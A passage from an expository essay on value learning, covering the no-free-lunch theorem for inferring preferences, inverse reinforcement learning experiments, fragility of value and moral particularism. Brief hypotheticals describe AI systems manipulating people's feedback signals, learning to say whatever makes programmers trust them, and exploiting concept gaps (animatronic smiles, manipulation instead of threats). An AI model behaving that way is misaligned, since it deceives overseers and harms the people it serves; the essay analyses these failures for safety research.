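Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If the measure counts a program's running time as well as its length, the indifferent pair is still almost as simple as π itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but someone could still use the indifferent pair for some situations and the fully rational pair for the rest, in whatever proportion makes the combined planner and reward function equally complex.

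### Cake and salad

Suppose a woman eats cake at lunch with friends and afterwards says she wishes she had chosen the salad. At least four planner-reward pairs predict both what she did and what she said.

| Pair | What she values | How she gets from values to behaviour | What an AI serving those values would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | Her health, more than the taste of cake | She gives in when the cake is near, then speaks honestly | Help her get the salad |
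| Politeness | The taste of cake, and her friends' good opinion | She plans well for both, so she eats the cake and says what her friends like to hear | Bring cake, and not contradict her |
| Indifference | Nothing | A fixed rule produces the act and then the statement | Anything at all |
| Anti-rationality | Avoiding the cake, and avoiding saying those words | She always picks the option she values least | Steer her away from both |

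In the temptation pair, suppose the cake is worth 5 to her as soon as she eats it, and the salad is worth 8, but only later, when she feels the benefit. In hyperbolic discounting, a common model of temptation, a person divides the value of a delayed reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. If k and d are both 1, the salad is worth only 8 ÷ 2 = 4 to her when she orders, so she takes the cake. Later, when the cake is no longer in front of her, she compares 8 with 5 and regrets her choice.

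Asking her whether she meant it would not show which pair is right, because her answer is another act that each pair can explain, just as each could explain the cake. Suppose she says yes. On the temptation pair, she says so because it is true. On the politeness pair, she says so because admitting the truth would spoil the effect. On the indifferent pair, her fixed rule outputs a yes. On the anti-rational pair, yes is another thing she would have preferred not to say.

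The politeness pair as it stands would fail if she ordered salad whenever she ate alone and was sure that nobody would find out, because a wish for her friends' good opinion would no longer explain her behaviour. But someone could then add that she also likes to think of herself as healthy, and that this matters more to her when there is nobody to impress. Behaviour can refute a particular pair once its planner is fully specified, but it can't refute every pair that contains the wrong reward function. Further tests wouldn't help, because the complete table already includes every lunch that anyone could arrange for her.

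### Adding normative assumptions

Most people would choose the temptation pair or the politeness pair, and would reject the other two without thinking about it. Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation is that their theorem applies to people as well as machines, so people who agree about each other's values must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. These are called normative assumptions, and they concern which parts of behaviour express values and which are mistakes.

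One such assumption is that what a person says calmly about a past choice, with nothing to gain, counts for more than the choice itself. If the woman's remark meets those conditions, this assumption favours the salad. Economists who rely on revealed preference assume instead that people choose rationally, which implies that she wanted the cake. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that revealed preference is often an adequate approximation, but point out that someone who fails to reach a goal she could have reached didn't necessarily want to fail. They see their result as an instance of David Hume's point that what is the case does not by itself imply what ought to be.

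Adding normative assumptions seems the best reply to the theorem, though it accepts the sceptic's main claim. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few simple normative assumptions would be enough for an AI to infer the rest from data, but they have no proof of this. An AI that takes a person's reply about a case as the label already makes one such assumption, that her replies, unlike her choices of lunch, express what she thinks without error. Armstrong and Mindermann resist this as a general solution because people's judgements about their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

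A result in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) shows why an assumption is needed. The paper considers two possible worlds that produce the same archive of a person's past, although she would prefer a different action in each. A procedure that sees only the archive has the same chance of choosing a given action in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. A longer archive of the same kind doesn't help. Reliable statements of her preferences, experiments, or justified limits on which worlds are possible could distinguish the two. Given a complete table of her behaviour, further experiments don't help, and her statements help only if someone has grounds for calling them reliable.

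### Looking inside the person

The theorem concerns behaviour, so it doesn't apply directly to someone who can examine the process that produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards give her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the last two tens, which is unlikely. He has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls.

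Alice may call because she wants the money, or because she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet both can lead to the same action. If she wants the money, her reasoning could be described by a short program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. If she wants to lose, the program could instead estimate that chance from Bob's manner and call if it is below one half. Both programs call in this hand because her cards are good and Bob seems confident. Anyone who could read the program Alice is running would know which outcome she wanted, even though her action is the same.

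This reply works only if the reader knows what the parts of the program mean. A variable labelled "chance of winning" might stand for something else, and neurons have no labels. The reader also needs a rule for deciding which representations in a person's head count as her values. Someone who imagines what her sister would order, for example, has her sister's tastes represented in her own head. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on inferring values from faulty models of people, describe a pilot who reflexively hits back when attacked, and ask whether the blow reveals anything about his values. Software that classifies actions from video would have an answer to that question built in, without anyone having argued for it.

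Even so, a normative assumption such as "what her own planning process treats as better is what she values" is more specific than anything available from behaviour, and many people would accept it. Evidence about the brain may therefore help more with the problem the theorem raises than further evidence about behaviour would. A complete predictive model doesn't contain evidence about the brain, because it only matches histories with actions.

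### Learning the biases from data

Another approach is to let the AI infer a person's biases together with her values. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a system that assigns a starting probability to each of many possible descriptions of a person and updates these probabilities after every observed action. Each description specifies her preferences, her beliefs about the world, her level of random error, her degree of hyperbolic discounting, and whether she foresees that she will be tempted.

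The test case is a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. One walker takes the shortest path towards the café, passes a donut shop on the way, and goes in. If she had wanted a donut all along, she would have gone to the nearer branch. The system infers either that her choices are very noisy or that she preferred the café and failed to foresee the temptation. Another walker takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop. The system can explain this detour by supposing that she wanted to avoid temptation, or that she was heading for the noodle shop and didn't know it had closed.

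Evans and colleagues compared the system with human judges. In one experiment, 50 people saw three lunches, two at the donut shop and one at the café. The system gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the judges agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points. A system that didn't allow for temptation rated a preference for the donuts as more likely. The result suggests that people don't simply count choices when they infer preferences, although 54% is too close to half to show that most people would favour the café. The experiment measured success by agreement with the judges, so it tests whether the system's normative assumptions match theirs but not whether those assumptions are right. Evans and colleagues listed finding another standard as a priority for later work.

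A system that ignores a person's biases can be confidently wrong about what they value. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a different Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last. After watching her put it off for six days, a system that assumes she chooses well apart from random noise is very confident that she doesn't care about the task, while one that allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident of that. They also describe someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A system that assumes she enjoys boring work predicts her correctly 99% of the time. One with the right model of her goal could be right every time, but a few small errors elsewhere would make it less accurate than the first. A designer who selects for accuracy might therefore keep the system that is wrong about what she wants.

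Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner without naming possible biases in advance. They simulated agents moving around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were optimal, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and each kind also had a version with random noise. The researchers used a neural network as the planner and adjusted it until its output matched the agents' behaviour. Because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to a planner that can take any form, they tried two ways of limiting it. In one, the system was given the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples and learned the planner from those. In the other, it was given no true rewards, but its planner was first trained to imitate an optimal agent and then adjusted.

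They scored each method by using the rewards it inferred to plan new behaviour and measuring how much of the maximum true reward that behaviour earned.

| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learn the planner from cases with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting from a near-optimal one | 86.4% |
| Assume optimal choice with random noise | 79.7% |
| Assume optimal choice | 67.0% |
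| Learn the planner and rewards together with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The last row comes close to demonstrating the theorem experimentally. When learning from an optimal agent, the method that started with no assumption predicted the agent's moves in new grids 72.4% of the time, against 63.6% for the method that started from a near-optimal planner. The no-assumption method was the best predictor among those that used a neural network, but it was one of the worst of them at inferring what the agent wanted, and the rewards it inferred were almost worthless.

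Each method that did well relied on a normative assumption, either that the agent is nearly rational or that someone already knows what it wants in most cases. With an optimal agent, an exact planner earned about 98% of the maximum, while the neural networks earned 87% to 89%. Shah and colleagues judged that the loss from using the networks outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Every agent was simulated and used the same planner on every grid, whereas real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

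A bias can even make a person's values easier to infer, if the AI knows which bias it is. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an agent near a hole with rewards beyond it. A rational agent moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so its move reveals nothing about them. An optimistic agent risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, so the direction of its move shows what it wants.

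### How much behaviour reveals once the planner is fixed

Economists and computer scientists have also worked out how much remains ambiguous when everyone agrees on the planner. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if a person chooses nearly optimally, with a certain kind of random noise, her behaviour in a single environment determines her reward function except for two kinds of change. The first affects only situations she never reaches. The second, potential shaping, is like paying her five pounds whenever she enters a room and charging her the same amount whenever she leaves. The payments cancel out over time, so they don't alter her choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the same limit and explains how researchers get a single answer by adding a condition on the rewards.

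Such ambiguities can do harm when circumstances change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an estimate that always fits perfectly, in which the reward of each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This is a probabilistic version of the fully rational pair, in which she wants to do whatever she does. If she takes the bus because the footbridge is closed, the estimate gives the bus a high reward, even after the footbridge reopens. Experiments in several environments might separate her liking for buses from her need to cross the river, but only under some assumption about how she chooses.

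Transport researchers face this problem when they estimate how much travellers value their time. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), they can infer a traveller's payoffs from her choices only by making assumptions about the routes open to her, what she knew, how the network behaves and how random her choices are. If their model of how she plans is wrong, the calculation still produces a reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that this function is well defined but need not be the person's own. Theories that allow people to improve also need an assumption about how they improve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a person who is still learning to act well, and assume either that her average shortfall shrinks towards zero or that she settles into noisy, near-optimal behaviour. They prove guarantees for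 some methods and show that in other settings no guarantee is possible.

Nobody will ever have a perfect account of human error, so a great deal depends on whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found reasons for both worry and hope. They proved that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. But their proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that the AI happened to observe, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under a further condition, they proved that

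expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average error in the model of the person

where c measures how sharply her choices respond to changes in the reward. Roughly speaking, the condition rules out people who come to like an option less as its reward rises. If it holds, better models of people bring a better guarantee about their values.

Hong and colleagues tested this on simulated agents and on ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. As the researchers moved their model from near-optimal play towards an imitation of the players, its estimate of what the players wanted steadily improved. The unknown reward in these experiments was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. Finding out where someone wants to land is much easier than finding out what she values when nobody knows which features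 of the world matter to her.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a more general analysis. They studied the three standard planners: optimal choice, a softened version in which better actions are more likely, and a version that rewards the person for keeping her behaviour random. For all three, the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the AI uses the inferred reward in the environment where it learned it, but they found no such guarantee for new environments. They also found that slightly misjudging how much a person discounts the future, or how her environment works, can make the inferred reward very inaccurate.

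Hong and colleagues had derived a reassuring bound for errors of these same two kinds. Their result differs from Skalse and Abate's largely because of what they assumed. They supposed that a single reward function fits the data best, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases, and they measured the distance between reward functions in a way that can make very different ones look close. They acknowledged that they were setting ambiguity aside. Their result gives grounds for optimism about narrow tasks in which the form of the reward is known, but Skalse and Abate's analysis is more relevant to an AI that is supposed to make plans in unfamiliar circumstances.

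### Keeping several candidates

An AI might not need to settle on one account of the person's values. It could keep several possible accounts and act only in ways that are acceptable under all of them, as in the cautious procedure for learning the concept of coercion.

This reply fails without normative assumptions, because the set then contains every reward function along with its opposite, and whatever the AI gains under one it loses under the other. Doing nothing isn't safe either, since inaction is the worst option under some of these functions. The result about half of the largest possible regret applies to any policy, including a very cautious one.

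The reply looks much better with some normative assumptions. If the AI may assume that the woman at lunch isn't anti-rational and cares about something, the temptation and politeness pairs remain. Putting both dishes within reach and letting her choose is tolerable under either pair, though not ideal, since it leaves the temptation in place. One commenter on Christiano's essay suggested a similar default, in which the AI protects a person's agency when her preferences are unclear, even if this satisfies them less well. That default is itself a fairly modest normative assumption.

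Sometimes there may be no single reward function to find. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a person as having several competing utility functions. Suppose she prefers the cake for its taste and the salad for her health, and has no fixed rate of exchange between the two. She still has to order something, so she acts on some weighting of them, which may vary from one lunch to the next. Her choice then reveals the weighting she used that day. An AI that took this for a settled preference would be mistaken, and it would describe her more accurately by keeping both utility functions than by choosing between them.

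### Which verdicts the argument affects

The argument doesn't affect whether an AI can predict the person's actual verdicts. All the pairs that fit the complete table necessarily make the same predictions about what she will say. If she would call the savings default coercive when asked today, the temptation pair, the politeness pair and the indifferent pair all predict that answer. If an AI only has to label plans as she would label them now, it doesn't need a planner or a reward function.

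All compatible pairs predict the same considered verdicts from her after a given course of reflection, but they differ on whether that reflection corrects her mistakes or introduces new ones. An AI needs a normative assumption to settle this, just as it does to settle whether the cake or the regret was the mistake. If there are correct verdicts, the AI needs a further assumption to connect them with her answers.

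The argument also applies to some normative concepts because their definitions depend on what a person values. Suppose a man signs away his savings after reading a cleverly written message. Under one pair, he is rational throughout and wants to keep his savings except after reading such messages, when he wants to give them away. Under another, he always wants to keep them, and the message stops him from acting on that wish. Both pairs predict the same behaviour, but the message is manipulative only under the second. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that an AI overrides a person's reward function when it puts him in a situation where his behaviour scores badly by that function. An AI can't apply this definition until somebody has settled what he values, although it can predict whether he would call the message manipulative without settling that.

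## The case that normative concepts outrun any set of examples

An AI could set aside what a person ultimately values and try to learn only how she uses a single word, such as "coercive" or "happy", from cases she has labelled. Some sceptics think this would also fail, because values contain more information than any practical set of examples conveys. Several moral philosophers suspect a different problem, that the cases an evaluative concept covers may have nothing in common that a learner could notice without first sharing human concerns.

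### Complexity and fragility of value

Arbital's *Complexity of value* sets out Yudkowsky's argument about information in detail. Suppose an AI has to act well using only the goals it has when its designers finish it, with no further evidence about people. The thesis is that even the shortest full description of suitable goals would be long. Arbital illustrates this with William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, which includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Pursuing one item may not secure the others, even though people often defend one as a means to another, for instance by saying that freedom makes us happy. A powerful system that cared only about happiness would have little use for freedom, because it could get more happiness by making a huge number of brains and setting them all to maximum happiness.

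Arbital then imagines designers trying to teach an AI what "worthwhile happiness" is. The AI suggests filling the universe with tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After some explanation and several labelled datasets, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre. After more explanation, it suggests a person living in a perfect simulation. The designers reply that believing true things matters, and so does having real relationships instead of hallucinated ones, so the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer rules out one proposal but doesn't settle the next, which depends on something else the designers care about and haven't mentioned. Arbital admits that the example is a poor one, because the AI guesses remarkably badly and a system that could already predict people would know not to suggest the wire.

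If human values followed from one simple principle, the designers could just state it. Jeremy Bentham thought the principle was pleasure, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the compression of sensory information. Arbital predicts that every such attempt will fail, because most long strings of data have no shorter description. It gives the proportion of 1,000-byte strings that can be compressed to 990 bytes as less than 1 in 1,024, though the real proportion is about 1 in 10^24, because ten bytes are 80 bits. But this applies to strings chosen at random, and human values came from evolution, upbringing and culture, which often produce regularities. The length of Frankena's list and the poor record of attempts to shorten it are better evidence that no simple principle underlies human values.

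Fragility of value is the further thesis that a nearly complete description of our values can be worthless. In Arbital's example, an AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes that define worthwhile happiness may produce 0% of the possible value instead of 95%, because the missing bytes contained the requirement that somebody be conscious to experience the happiness. The damage depends on which bytes are missing and on how much power the AI has. A person with a slightly wrong idea of happiness usually does limited harm because she lacks the power to remake the world to fit it.

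Arbital also argues that an AI that learns to act well on a varied set of moral problems may still act badly on one unlike all of them, if values lack the small core that good factual reasoning has. That core is roughly a preference for hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. Arbital uses it to explain how abilities that natural selection shaped for questions about fruit trees, snakes and rivals later let people work out general relativity. Arbital recommends suspicion of an AI that seems to get correct moral answers with no apparent source for them, since it may have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it. There is less reason for this suspicion when a system is trained on human writing, because that writing includes people's opinions on countless matters that the system's designers never labelled.

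### Inductions that nobody foresaw

Soares uses the term "unforeseen inductions" for cases where a learner's examples fit a rule that nobody had in mind. He retells an old parable about software trained to spot tanks hidden among trees. It did very well on photographs held back from training and badly on new ones. The photographer had taken the pictures of empty woods on a sunny day and those of tanks on a cloudy one, so the software had learned to measure brightness.

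The same thing could happen with happiness. Suppose the designers correctly label real cases of happy people as good and real cases of pointless suffering as bad. The simplest rule that fits these labels may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are good. An AI that follows this rule builds Hibbard's animatronic figures, although nobody wrote a happiness recogniser into its goal. An example of an animatronic figure labelled "worthless" would have helped, but the designers could easily leave it out because the label seems too obvious to need saying.

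A learner with this gap in its concept might never notice it in ordinary life, where nearly everything that looks like a happy person is one, but the gap matters when an AI optimises for the concept. Soares describes possible outcomes by three quantities: the number of human-shaped objects that seem happy, their average size, and their average moral worth. In almost all human experience, these objects are about two metres tall and matter morally, so the examples don't show the three quantities varying separately. If the AI's goal depends only on the number, size and moral worth are free to change. Halving the size doubles the number that can be made from a fixed amount of material, so the AI makes the figures as small and simple as it can, and the smallest things that can imitate a smile have little moral worth. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that an optimiser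 in this position "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

This can happen to very simple systems. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by variation and selection, to develop a circuit that oscillates. They ran it on real hardware, and it produced a circuit that used the board's tracks as part of a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. The algorithm would have produced an ordinary oscillator on a simulated board containing every feature that people thought relevant.

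Manipulation by text alone could be such a gap for coercion. If no labelled plan involves it, the threat definition fits all the examples. An AI that needs people's cooperation and may not threaten them will then find that manipulation is effective and is permitted under its own concept. It would choose manipulation far more often than someone picking plans at random.

### What a model of the person changes

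Arbital states the complexity thesis only for goals that designers write in directly. It exempts designs that add a level of indirection, including an AI that learns from labelled data and asks about ambiguities. This exemption matters because the length of a description depends on what its reader already has. Ten characters on a library card can pick out one book among a million if the reader is in the library. Similarly, "whatever this person would call coercive after an hour's thought" is a short description for an AI that has a complete model of her, even if describing the concept from scratch would take pages.

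The Kolmogorov complexity of a concept, K(concept), may be large while K(concept | model), the length of the shortest program that produces the concept when given the model, is small. Arbital's *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved* accepts this possibility, because all the complexity of what people value must in some sense be inside their brains, and it sees no strong reason to think that a rule for extracting that complexity would have to be complex too.

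A standard bound from learning theory gives an idea of how much this could save. Suppose the AI has a list of N candidate concepts, one of which is right, and receives m correctly labelled cases drawn independently at random. Call a concept bad if it would mislabel more than a fraction ε of such cases. A bad concept gets a single case right with probability less than 1 − ε, so it gets all m right with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are fewer than N bad concepts, so the probability that any of them fits every example is less than N × e^(−εm). To keep this below some small failure probability δ, it is enough that

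m ≥ (1 ÷ ε) × (ln N + ln(1 ÷ δ))

With ε and δ both set to 0.01, the AI needs about 555,000 examples to learn a concept that takes 1,000 bytes to describe, because the concept is one of 2^8000 candidates and ln N is about 5,545. If the AI has a model of the person and needs only a 100-bit pointer into that model, there are 2^100 candidates, ln N is about 69, and about 7,400 examples are enough. Someone who labelled one case a minute for eight hours a day would finish the smaller set in just over two weeks and the larger one in more than three years.

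Arbital's 1,000 bytes is an illustration, not a measurement, and 100 bits is an optimistic guess, because it has room for only about a dozen typed characters. A 100-byte pointer would take about 56,000 examples. But the formula gives a number that is always sufficient, and an AI that chose its own questions might need far fewer.

More seriously, the guarantee covers only new cases drawn in the same way as the examples. If those cases include no animatronic figures, a concept that counts such figures as happy people makes no errors by this measure, and no number of further examples of the same kind would rule it out.

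Rare errors in a concept can become common when an AI searches for the best plan. Suppose its concept of coercion is wrong about one ordinary plan in a hundred, always by classifying a coercive plan as harmless. If the AI carried out a random plan, it would have a 1% chance of making this mistake. If it instead searches 1,000 plans for the most effective one, about ten of them will be coercive plans that it classifies as harmless. Coercion is often effective, so the AI may well choose one of those ten. The concept could therefore be wrong about most of the plans the AI carries out, even though it is right about 99% of the plans it considers.

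### The missing rule

A short pointer is useful only if somebody can find it. Arbital claimed that nobody had yet proposed a satisfactory rule, even in principle, for deriving what people value from a model of them or a stream of observations of them. The claim also covered modest tasks, such as developing molecular nanotechnology, using it to make one strawberry, and then stopping, with minimal side effects.

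Arbital illustrates the difficulty with a simple rule in which the AI serves utility function U₁ if a person sends signal 1, and U₂ if they send signal 2. If U₁ is easier to satisfy, the AI does better by making sure the signal is 1, whatever the person thinks. People also make mistakes, and some plans go wrong in ways that nobody notices until it is too late. Having the AI learn the rule from feedback doesn't avoid these problems, because the feedback is another signal from people. The AI might learn something like "the outcome was good if the humans smiled", which works in small trials and fails later.

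Looking up what the person would say is an easy rule to state, but it gives only her actual verdicts. Hibbard's formula for scoring futures by simulated people's ratings is an explicit rule of the kind Arbital calls for, though it is arguably unsatisfactory by Arbital's standards because it gives mistaken ratings full weight. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) presents a more recent formula that calculates some of a person's values from others, so it needs some of her values as a starting point.

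### Whether the cases share a pattern

The argument about information assumes that there is a concept to describe, however long the description. Moral particularists doubt this. The strongest form of their view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, is that there are no defensible moral principles, and that a morally perfect person would not be someone who applies them, since principles are at best crutches.

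Almost everyone accepts that two actions can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. John McDowell, a philosopher whose work inspired many particularists, argues that even so, there may be no way to group exactly the cruel acts together in neutral terms, without words such as "cruel" or "wrong". Nobody could then learn from neutral descriptions how to continue a list of cruel acts, however long it was. To see why the acts belong together, one might have to understand the word "cruel" already.

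Philosophers call this idea shapelessness. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* defines it as the claim that the things to which an evaluative term correctly applies, actual or possible, are not unified by any real similarity that one could understand without evaluative terms. The claim is about what is possible in principle, so even a pattern too complicated for any human to state would refute it.

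Coercion makes it plausible that normative concepts outrun any set of examples. A robber with a gun, a stream of messages meant to wear someone down, and a landlord who mentions a tenant's immigration status during an argument about rent are all coercive, but they have little in common physically. The landlord might also say the same words while helping the tenant with a form, without coercing anyone.

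Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, supports his view with holism about reasons, the claim that a feature which counts in favour of one action can count against another, or not count at all. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), a remark's being funny is usually a reason to make it. It may be no reason at all if the remark would also be offensive, and a stronger reason than usual if the mood is too sombre. Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that anyone who accepts shapelessness must also accept holism and particularism.

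Holism alone doesn't show that there is no pattern. The features that cancel or strengthen a reason might follow rules that an AI could learn. Kant arguably held a view of this kind, since he thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an action only when pursuing it is consistent with the moral law.

### How people learn from a limited number of cases

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith think there must be a pattern. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), they describe someone who learns that an action breaks a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and judges it right. When she learns that many more people died as a result, she judges it wrong again. They use this story to show that moral judgements respond to ordinary descriptive information, though a particularist could tell the same story.

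*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) presents their main argument as one about learning. People can meet only a limited number of the cases to which a moral word applies, but they go on to apply the word to new ones, so they must have picked up something that the cases share. What the cases share may be complicated, and it may be a list of alternatives. Games, for instance, might each have at least one of several features even if no single feature is common to all games. But if right actions had nothing in common apart from being right, it would be incredible that people apply the word "right" to them so consistently.

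If this is correct, an AI could learn the same pattern from enough cases. Tsu collects four replies.

- Jay Garfield argues that people couldn't learn an enormously complex pattern, and that if the pattern were short and clear, somebody would have managed to state it by now.
- Dancy appeals to Eleanor Rosch's experiments, in which people took less time to identify a robin as a bird than a penguin. People may learn the features of typical cases, which other cases need not share.
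- John Horty's work on default reasoning suggests that people learn generalisations with exceptions. They conclude that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird, and withdraw the conclusion when they hear that Tweety is a penguin.
- McDowell's view suggests that the pattern is in people's responses, not in the actions.

Garfield's reply seems weak, since people can recognise cats and grammatical sentences without being able to say how. The appeals to typical cases and to defaults explain how people could learn a concept whose cases share no common feature, which weakens Jackson, Pettit and Smith's inference. They would be little obstacle to an AI, though, since it could learn typical cases and generalisations, as long as it could also learn how to measure similarity to those cases and which exceptions the generalisations have. Dancy also defends particularism against the charge that it makes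 moral learning impossible, in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). He accepts for the sake of argument that people learn moral concepts from instances, but denies that this requires the instances to be similar in a way that only his opponents can accept.

McDowell's reply is the most important one for AI. Quoting the philosopher Stanley Cavell, he says that people can apply a concept to new cases because they share interests, feelings, a sense of humour, and a sense of what is outrageous or what counts as a rebuke. Tsu gives the example of an elderly man in China who dances in colourful costume before his aged parents. A Chinese onlooker sees filial piety, but a foreigner could watch many such dances and notice everything they have in common without knowing why the word "piety" applies.

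The foreigner doesn't have a complete model of the Chinese onlooker, however. An AI that had one could predict which new acts she would call pious, including acts that look nothing like a dance, because whatever shared concerns guide her answers also shape the rows of the table. It could work out her response to each new act without finding a pattern in the acts themselves. It would then classify acts as she does, though this leaves open whether it would understand piety as she does.

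So shapelessness doesn't prevent an AI from learning actual verdicts. A finite brain produces those verdicts, and someone could describe that brain in purely physical terms, so the pattern "acts that would lead this brain to produce the word 'pious'" can be specified without evaluative vocabulary. McDowell's view concerns the acts to which *competent* users would apply the word. Competent users can still be wrong about a case when they are tired, prejudiced or misinformed, and to discount those errors an AI needs to know which conditions make an answer reliable. Väyrynen notes that a theory of this sort leads to shapelessness if nobody can specify the right responses and conditions without evaluative terms. A complete model helps a great deal in predicting what people would say under any given conditions, but it doesn't settle which conditions to use.

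Väyrynen also cautions against treating moral concepts as a special case, because the concept of pain may be shapeless too. Creatures with very different bodies might feel pain while sharing no physical feature that explains it. This would hardly show that people can't learn to recognise pain. He has found no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature. McDowell claims only to remove a prejudice against it, and the strongest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone explicitly defend is that evaluative concepts are shapeless for all we know.

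The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises a more modest argument for patterns by Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge. They accept holism, but argue that a wise person could judge new cases reliably only if there were a limited number of possible reasons, and a limited number of factors that switch them on or off in regular ways. One reply is that moral wisdom is a skill that works across a wide range of cases but can still fail in radically new circumstances. If so, this is a problem for value learning, because a powerful AI would create new circumstances that the people it learned from might be unable to judge reliably.

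### What examples alone cannot fix

Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that examples never determine a general concept by themselves. In Tsu's version, something is grue if it looks green when examined up to today or blue when examined later. Every emerald examined so far fits both "green" and "grue" equally well, but the two words lead to conflicting predictions about emeralds examined tomorrow.

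We can construct a concept of coercion with the same defect. Under this concept, a plan is coercive if it threatens someone and dates from before next January, or if it threatens nobody and dates from afterwards. The concept gives the right label to every robbery and every sale of bread so far. Whether it looks absurdly complicated depends on one's vocabulary. If "bleen" means the opposite combination of blue and green from "grue", someone who grew up with those two words would need to mention a date to define "green". A learner therefore brings its own sense of which cases are alike. Tsu makes this point against Jackson, Pettit and Smith, noting that jadeite and nephrite, the two minerals that people call jade, may count as similar or dissimilar depending on how one measures similarity.

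A complete model of the person solves much of Goodman's problem. The table contains what she would say about a plan next February, so the AI can check that she will still object to robbery. It can also learn from the table which plans she treats as alike, and use her sense of similarity instead of its own.

Saul Kripke's version of the problem, from his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, is harder to solve in this way. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines "quus" as an operation that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. All her past sums fit both addition and quus. Asked for 68 + 57, she says 125, and we would say she is right, given what she means by "plus". Kripke asks what makes it true that she meant addition all along.

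Kripke rejects the natural answer, that she was always disposed to say 125, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry when the numbers are long, her dispositions fit a strange operation that includes her errors, yet she still means addition and gets some sums wrong. So what she would say can differ from what she ought to say, given what she means.

The complete predictive model is a table of dispositions, so Kripke's objection applies to it. The table can show that she would call the savings default coercive, but not whether that answer follows from what she means by "coercive" or is a slip. We can check her answer to an addition problem against a procedure that nearly everyone accepts, but there is no such procedure for coercion. The closest substitute may be her own corrections after reflection, but those are also entries in the table and may contain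 slips too.

An AI is at no special disadvantage here, because everything a child hears while learning to talk is also consistent with grue and quus. Problems about following rules show that anyone who learns from examples relies on something besides the examples. According to Väyrynen, Gerald Lang has argued that these problems don't show that evaluative terms can't be codified.

### Inferring values from other values

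De Font-Reaulx thinks sceptics have overlooked something else a learner can rely on, but he begins with a problem much like theirs. People reveal their attitudes towards only a few outcomes, but a powerful AI would affect many others, including some that have never happened. Statistical methods work well when there are many similar precedents, as when Spotify predicts whether someone will like an unfamiliar band, but they are unreliable for new technologies and unprecedented disasters.

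Yet people easily make such predictions about each other. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things the cousin surely values, such as good health. In his view, many human values are related this way. People want one outcome because they expect it to help bring about another, and an AI could use this structure to generate new predictions.

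He expresses the idea in a formula. The value V of an outcome o to a person is

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

where r(o) is the value that o has for her in itself, and each Impact term is the difference that she expects o to make to some other outcome x that she cares about. In a simplified form,

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)]

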